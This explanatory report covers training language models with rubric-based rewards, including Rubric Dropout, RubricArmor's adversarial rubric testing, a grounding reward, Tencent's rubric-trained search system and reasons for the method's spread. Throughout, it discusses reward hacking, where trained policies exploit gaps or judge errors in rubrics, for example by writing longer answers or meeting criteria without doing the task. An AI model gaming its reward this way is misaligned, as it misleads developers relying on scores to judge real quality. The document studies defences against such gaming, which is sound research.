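Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and the program independently leaves out half of all criteria, it removes all three only about one time in eight. The Block Dropout variant groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, although the largest difference again involves the inconsistent 4-billion-parameter medical runs.

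Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. POW3R, which shifts weight toward criteria that some answers in a group currently meet and others don't, also scored 1.2 points lower than no intervention on HealthBench-Hard. The test used a simplified version of POW3R, but the result suggests a danger in the approach, because it would also add weight to a criterion that the model has just learned to exploit in some of its answers.

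Rubric Dropout mainly limits the harm from judge error. With it, the share of ResearchQA criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The method doesn't make the judge more accurate, and it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Claude also graded with rubrics, so the experiments don't show whether judges without a rubric would prefer the resulting answers.

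### RubricArmor: testing a rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that repeatedly tests a rubric with flawed answers and revises it. In one example, a user asks for the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the city's name. The revised rubric also checks the location.

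In each round, one model call tries to produce an answer that passes the current rubric but fails the task. Another call, without access to the rubric, checks whether the flaw is real and serious. If it is, the system revises the rubric and keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a review finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for at most seven rounds.

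The researchers measured how often GPT-4.1 Mini, judging with the rubrics, gave the better of two answers the higher score, and averaged the results over nine sets of comparisons.

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One direct request to a model | 70.1% |
| Refined with strong answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor, describing possible flaws without writing the answers | 71.7% |
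| RubricArmor, writing answers without deliberate flaws | 72.8% |
| RubricArmor, full method | 77.1% |

The method needs both parts because a model that only imagines weaknesses may change something that was never wrong, and an ordinary answer may not expose any weakness. The rubrics barely grew, from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 in one group of tests, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than additional ones.

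RubricArmor mainly addresses gaps in the rubric, including criteria too vague to enforce. It may also reduce judge error, because the revised criteria include the facts a judge needs. The revised rubrics improved accuracy with each of the five other judges tested.

The team then used GRPO to train three small policies on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with directly written rubrics, 31.9% with the *Chasing the Tail* method and 33.6% with RubricArmor. The adjustment matters because longer answers were the most visible symptom in Scale AI's runs. The same policy's average on HealthBench-Hard, which was not used in training, rose from 28.9% to 32.2% with RubricArmor and to 29.6% with directly written rubrics.

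The researchers describe this as indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. They measured the quality of the finished policies but, unlike the two Scale AI studies, didn't track the training judge against a stronger one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite filled every role in writing and revising the rubrics. If it doesn't recognize an error, it is unlikely to write an answer that exposes the gap in the rubric or to confirm that the error matters.

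### A separate reward for supported claims

Some omissions from a rubric are general enough for a developer to handle outside it. For example, a list of facts to include can't anticipate every false statement an answer might add. In *From Refuse to Richness* (August 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi combined a rubric with a separate check for unsupported claims.

Their rubrics list required and optional points for each question. The coverage score $C$ is 0.8 times the share of required points covered, and optional points can add up to 0.2 once the answer has covered all the required ones. The grounding score $G$ is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. Support has to come from the document supplied with the question or, if there is none, from reliable general knowledge. A third term, $P$, is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one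 that the untrained model wrote. The combined reward is

$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

The team trained Qwen3-4B with different parts of this reward and measured the results on four tests of long factual answers. Grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence.

| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
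| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Training on the rubric alone more than doubled the number of factual sentences but cut the share of fully supported answers by more than half. Training on grounding alone had the opposite problem, because the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences is to write fewer sentences. In early runs with another model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Only the combined reward substantially improved both grounding and coverage, though each improved less than it did when rewarded alone.

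An answer loses the whole 0.5 for grounding if it contains even one unsupported sentence. Ignoring $P$, an answer that covers every required point but includes an unsupported sentence scores 0.32, while a fully supported answer that covers only a quarter of the points scores 0.58. The penalty is also the same for one unsupported sentence as for ten. If every answer in a GRPO group contains at least one, the grounding term cancels out and the policy has no direct incentive to reduce the number. A score based on the share of supported sentences would avoid this, but a policy could then raise its score by adding trivial facts that are easy to support.

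The method fills a gap in the rubric but doesn't correct judge error, since a language model still decides which sentences have support. The best reward also depends on the model and the task. For the Llama model, a simpler reward that weighted grounding and coverage equally raised grounding to 49.9%, compared with 38.2% for the combined reward, with nearly the same coverage. For creative writing, where unsupported claims matter less, the Qwen policy trained on the rubric alone did best. It won 37.6% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, compared with 29.2% for the combined reward and 20.8% before training.

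## Why rubric grading spread so quickly

Training on rubrics was still rare at the end of 2024. By July 2025 Moonshot AI had used rubrics to train a trillion-parameter model, and by November 2026 Tencent was using them to train a search engine. The usual explanation is that verifiable rewards work for only a narrow range of tasks. That explains why developers wanted another kind of reward, but not why they chose rubrics, and several of the advantages people now credit to rubrics had existed since 2022.

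### Counting the papers

FreedomIntelligence's *Awesome-Rubrics*, a public reading list, allows a rough count. These are its papers on creating rubrics and training with them, counting each paper once and only if the list dates it by month:

| Period | Papers | Papers per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 7 | 1.2 |
| July to December 2025 | 16 | 2.7 |
| January to May 2026 | 40 | 8.0 |

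The table exaggerates the growth because it omits papers that the list labels by conference instead of by month. Thirteen of those fall under 2025, including *Rubrics as Rewards*, and three fall under 2026. Adding them gives 36 papers for all of 2025 and 43 for the first five months of 2026, so the monthly rate nearly tripled. The list's maintainers also choose which papers to include and may notice new ones more readily than old ones.

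Surveys soon followed. On 19 May 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues published *The Rules of the Game*, which they believed was the first comprehensive survey of rubrics for language models. They asked readers to report missing papers because the literature was growing so fast. Chen, Han and colleagues published another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, twelve days later, and FreedomIntelligence announced a third in June.

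### Rubrics in Tencent's search engine

Rubric grading is also used in search, not only in training chatbots to write better answers. A traditional search engine ranks each page by its relevance, for a person to scan the list. In Yuanbao Search, a commercial product from Tencent, a language model reads a few pages and writes a single answer, so the pages must together cover the whole question. If a user asks about a tablet's speed and price, three excellent pages about its speed are not enough.

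*From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained the system to choose better sets. For each query, ChatGPT, Claude and GLM write answers using web search, and a model extracts criteria from those answers. The model then reads the search engine's top 15 pages to make the criteria more specific. If a criterion contains a number, name or recent fact, the system checks it against search results before it enters the rubric.

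The rubric then trains all three stages of the search:

1. Retrieval narrows billions of pages to about a thousand.
2. Ranking reduces those to about twenty.
3. Selection picks the final three to eight. A judge scores each candidate set by the rubric, and the scores train an 8-billion-parameter policy with a modified form of GRPO.

The first two stages score pages one at a time and need millions of labels. Having a large model apply a rubric to every page would cost too much, so Tencent had a large model grade a sample and trained a small one to reproduce its grades.

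The company tested the new system on 5% of its traffic for 14 days, and people compared 1,000 of its answers with the old system's without knowing which was which. Lu and colleagues report an 8.52% improvement in answer quality, which is the share of answers that people judged better minus the share they judged worse. In separate tests, selection contributed 4.82 points, ranking 3.94 and retrieval 0.40. The old system had learned mainly from clicks and other user behavior, and the researchers credit the ranking gain partly to a larger underlying model. The result shows that a company can run a rubric-trained system at scale, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

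### Reasons that developers give and reasons that others infer

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models because some tasks are hard to verify and training a scalar model for them takes extensive human annotation. Tencent's engineers argue that no fixed standard suits every search, because news has to be recent, medical pages authoritative and product pages complete. Nvidia adopted generative judges, with or without written principles, partly to reduce reward hacking.

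Neither DeepSeek nor Tencent mentions benchmark scores or the convenience of reusing existing training code as a motive. Outsiders infer these motives from the circumstances. Companies have little reason to advertise them, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

A reason that already applied in 2022 can't by itself explain why so many developers adopted rubrics in 2025, though it may explain why they like them.

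| Proposed explanation | Who gives it | Already true by | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards covered too few tasks | Developers and outsiders | January 2025 | Timing, but not the choice of rubrics |
| Judges had become good enough | Developers and outsiders | 2023, at a high price | Timing, mainly through lower cost |
| Rubric scores fit GRPO | Outsiders | 2024 | Speed of adoption |
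| Editing criteria is cheaper than collecting preferences | Developers and outsiders | 2022 | Appeal |
| Developers can see which criterion moved | Developers and outsiders | 2024 | Appeal |
| Important benchmarks used rubrics | Inferred | May 2025 | Timing, in some fields |
| Data companies promoted rubrics | Inferred | July 2025 | Later spread |

### Tasks that a program can't grade

DeepSeek-R1 made the limits of verifiable rewards clear in January 2025, and four groups published work on training with written criteria that July and August. Of the explanations for the spread of rubric grading, these limits fit the timing best. Wolfe, an outside observer, makes the same connection, noting that models had advanced quickly on verifiable tasks and less evenly on others.

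Still, developers could already use scalar reward models for open-ended tasks, so the shortage of checkable tasks explains the move to rubrics only if the older alternatives were unsatisfactory. DeepSeek's trouble with R1's helpfulness model in long training runs is a better reason to look for a replacement than the shortage.

Verifiable rewards were still useful where they applied. In mathematics and code, Shan and Shao describe them as cheaper and less subjective than rubrics. They consider rubrics most useful where a task calls for partial credit, good explanations, safety or teaching skill. Huawei, however, used RLR3's rubrics even on image questions that already had checkable answers.

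### Better judges, and much cheaper ones

In their survey, Chen and colleagues credit GPT-4 and other capable evaluators with making structured evaluation feasible by 2023. Training on prompt-specific rubrics didn't take off until two years later, which suggests that judge quality was not the only obstacle.

Judges improved modestly in the meantime. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested their open-source grading software on students' answers to college chemistry questions. Gemini 3 Flash, a low-priced Google model, gave the correct verdict on 78.0% of the criteria, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An earlier study had measured 70.9% for GPT-4 and 86.8% for RoBERTa, a small and much older language model, which the researchers had trained on graded answers.

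A rubric can't make up for a judge model that is too weak. On a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%, which is about what chance would produce. Changing the judge made far more difference than the usual remedies, such as shuffling the answer options or adding examples.

Tencent's results suggest that rubrics were also part of the reason judges became good enough. On 2,000 pairs of page sets, its judge agreed with people 68.7% of the time when it rated usefulness directly and 79.3% when it had a rubric. Removing the criteria's weights barely mattered, at 79.0%. Without the specific criteria drawn from the top 15 pages, agreement fell to 74.3%, and without the negative criteria it fell to 72.8%. (RubricHub's developers had found negative criteria unhelpful in training.)

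Price may explain the delay better than accuracy. In 2023, Kim and colleagues wrote that grading a moderately large experiment with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging for a 50-step reinforcement learning run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts with detailed instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. With 32 prompts per step, eight answers to each and an average of 7.44 criteria, the run required about 95,000 verdicts, which cost roughly 13 cents per thousand. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the difference in cost is large enough to matter to a university group.

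The $12 bought only a small improvement. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 75.6% to 79.5%, and the number of answers with full marks rose from 21 to 30. The researchers had used those same prompts to choose the best of ten saved versions, which inflates the measured gain. When they generated new answers and graded them with GPT-5.4 mini, the gain was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The $12 also excludes the cost of the computing needed to train the policy.

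More importantly, it leaves out the cost of the rubrics, which experts had already written for a benchmark called AdvancedIF. Suppose a physician charges $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write a rubric. Each rubric then costs $50, and a set the size of HealthBench's costs $250,000. These rates are invented, but they show why rubric grading needed cheap rubrics as well as cheap judges to spread. Gunjal and colleagues made rubrics cheap in July 2025 by having models write them.

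### A score that existing software can use

By 2025, many developers had software for GRPO and could try rubrics by replacing only the component that scores answers. Shan and Shao attribute GRPO's popularity in rubric training to this compatibility. When DeepSeek replaced the scalar reward model with a generative one for V4, it kept GRPO, with settings close to those of its earlier models.

A scalar reward model also supplies a number, so compatibility made rubrics easy to try but gave no reason to prefer them to scalar reward models. Rubrics don't depend on GRPO either. Only about half of the 19 methods in Shan and Shao's main comparison use GRPO or a variant, while others use PPO or DPO, or train a reward model.

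Prompt-specific rubrics also make judging less efficient. A fixed set of principles is the same text in every request, so the server can process it once and reuse the result. When each prompt has its own rubric, the server has to process a new rubric for each prompt.

Tencent also changed the algorithm, because a single score for a set of pages doesn't show which choices were good, and ordinary GRPO would discourage every choice in a below-average set. When the policy produced a below-average set, Lu and colleagues instead trained it to imitate the best set in the group. On their measure of usefulness, the old selector scored 9.45. Imitating a stronger model's selections achieved most of the improvement without reinforcement learning, scoring 9.70, compared with 9.68 for ordinary GRPO and 9.73 for the modified method.

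### Changing a criterion and watching it move

Wolfe traces the appeal of editable criteria to safety training, where a company's rules change often and each change can make old preference labels obsolete. In an early example, Anthropic revised its principles in 2022.

Editing a criterion saves the most work when a few rules apply to every prompt, as in Constitutional AI. A developer with 110,000 separate rubrics, as in RubricHub, can't edit them by hand and has to generate them again, then check that the new versions are sound. Any model trained on the old criteria also needs more training. At Tencent, a new standard would have to change the page labels and then the retrieval and ranking models, and the full offline process takes one to two weeks. The difficulty of updating rubrics doesn't make preference data any cheaper, but it does make the saving smaller for large rubric sets. Lu and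 colleagues list keeping rubrics up to date on fast-changing topics as future work.

Separate verdicts on each criterion also let a developer see what the policy is learning. In the $12 run, scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet, which the average score alone would not have shown.

Rao and Callison-Burch also used verdicts to improve a model's instructions without training the model. Llama 3.1 8B wrote reviews of ten scientific papers, and a judge graded them on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. Another model then saw which criteria the reviews had failed and rewrote the instruction, which raised the score to 0.85. Instructions prepared by an expert scored about the same, at 0.82. With a different judge, the rewrite raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's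 version scored 0.78. The experiment didn't test a reviser that saw only an overall score and a general comment, so it isn't clear how much the separate verdicts contributed.

In GRPO, the policy doesn't receive the verdict on each criterion, because the trainer first adds the verdicts into one number. Developers have also been willing to give up separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a judge that returned one overall rating, and Kimi K2 weighed its rubrics internally. These choices suggest that seeing each criterion's verdict wasn't the main attraction. Shan and Shao nonetheless put interpretability first among the motives for the method, which may reflect what researchers value in a paper more than what developers need in a training run.

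### Benchmarks that reward the same skill

HealthBench came out in May 2025, two months before *Rubrics as Rewards*. Other rubric-scored benchmarks followed, covering research reports, legal work and professional reasoning. Shan and Shao describe one with 9,430 yes-or-no criteria drawn from expert-written articles and another with more than 2,500 criteria written by experts.

These benchmarks could encourage rubric training because they give developers who want a high score a reason to train on similar criteria, and because they provide ready-made rubrics. The $12 run relied on such rubrics, taking both its training and validation prompts from AdvancedIF. Its rubric scores rose, but its gain on IFEval, which a program grades, was not statistically significant.

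This evidence is circumstantial, because people who test open-ended answers and people who train models on them face the same problem and could have arrived at rubrics independently. Moonshot used rubrics for creative writing and conversation, where K2's most visible result was a ranking based on human votes. The benchmark explanation is strongest for medicine and research reports and weak for general assistants.

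Scores on these benchmarks also depend on the judge model, which makes them an awkward target. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests of three research systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's reports 62.0% of the marks, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 77.1%. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, and Gemini cost between a sixth and a fifth as much as Claude.

### Companies with expert work to sell

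*Rubrics as Rewards* came from a data company, Scale AI. In its summary of the paper, the company argues that rubrics turn people from "a simple preference labeler" into experts who design the criteria, and that expert insight is crucial. It calls the savings from smaller judges a major benefit for business customers. Another data company, Snorkel AI, ran a five-part series on rubrics in 2025. The third part, *The science of rubric design*, draws on the company's experience with customers, so some commercial demand already existed by that September.

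Scale AI sells expert work, so it gains if developers believe that good rubrics need experts. Its evidence for this is weaker than the summary of its paper suggests. The summary attributes the best rubrics to "expert guidance", but defines this as a reference answer from either a human expert or a stronger language model. In the paper itself, physicians' rubrics did no better than the best model-written ones. Scale AI published that result even though it does little to help sell physicians' time, and later published some of the clearest evidence of reward hacking with rubrics. Its commercial interest is a reason to be more skeptical of the summary than of the experiments.

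The size of the market for rubrics is hard to judge. Scale AI's summary gives neither prices nor sales, and OpenRubrics, RubricHub and DR Tulu show that developers can do a lot with generated rubrics, without buying any.

Scale AI's paper cannot have started the trend either. Kimi K2 was on a public leaderboard on 17 July 2025, six days before the paper appeared, and Moonshot must have designed its rubrics before then. The two August papers came too soon after Scale AI's for either team to have built its whole method in response. Scale AI's influence is easier to see later, when Li and colleagues rewrote the rubrics for its medical questions and a growing number of papers used *Rubrics as Rewards* as the baseline.
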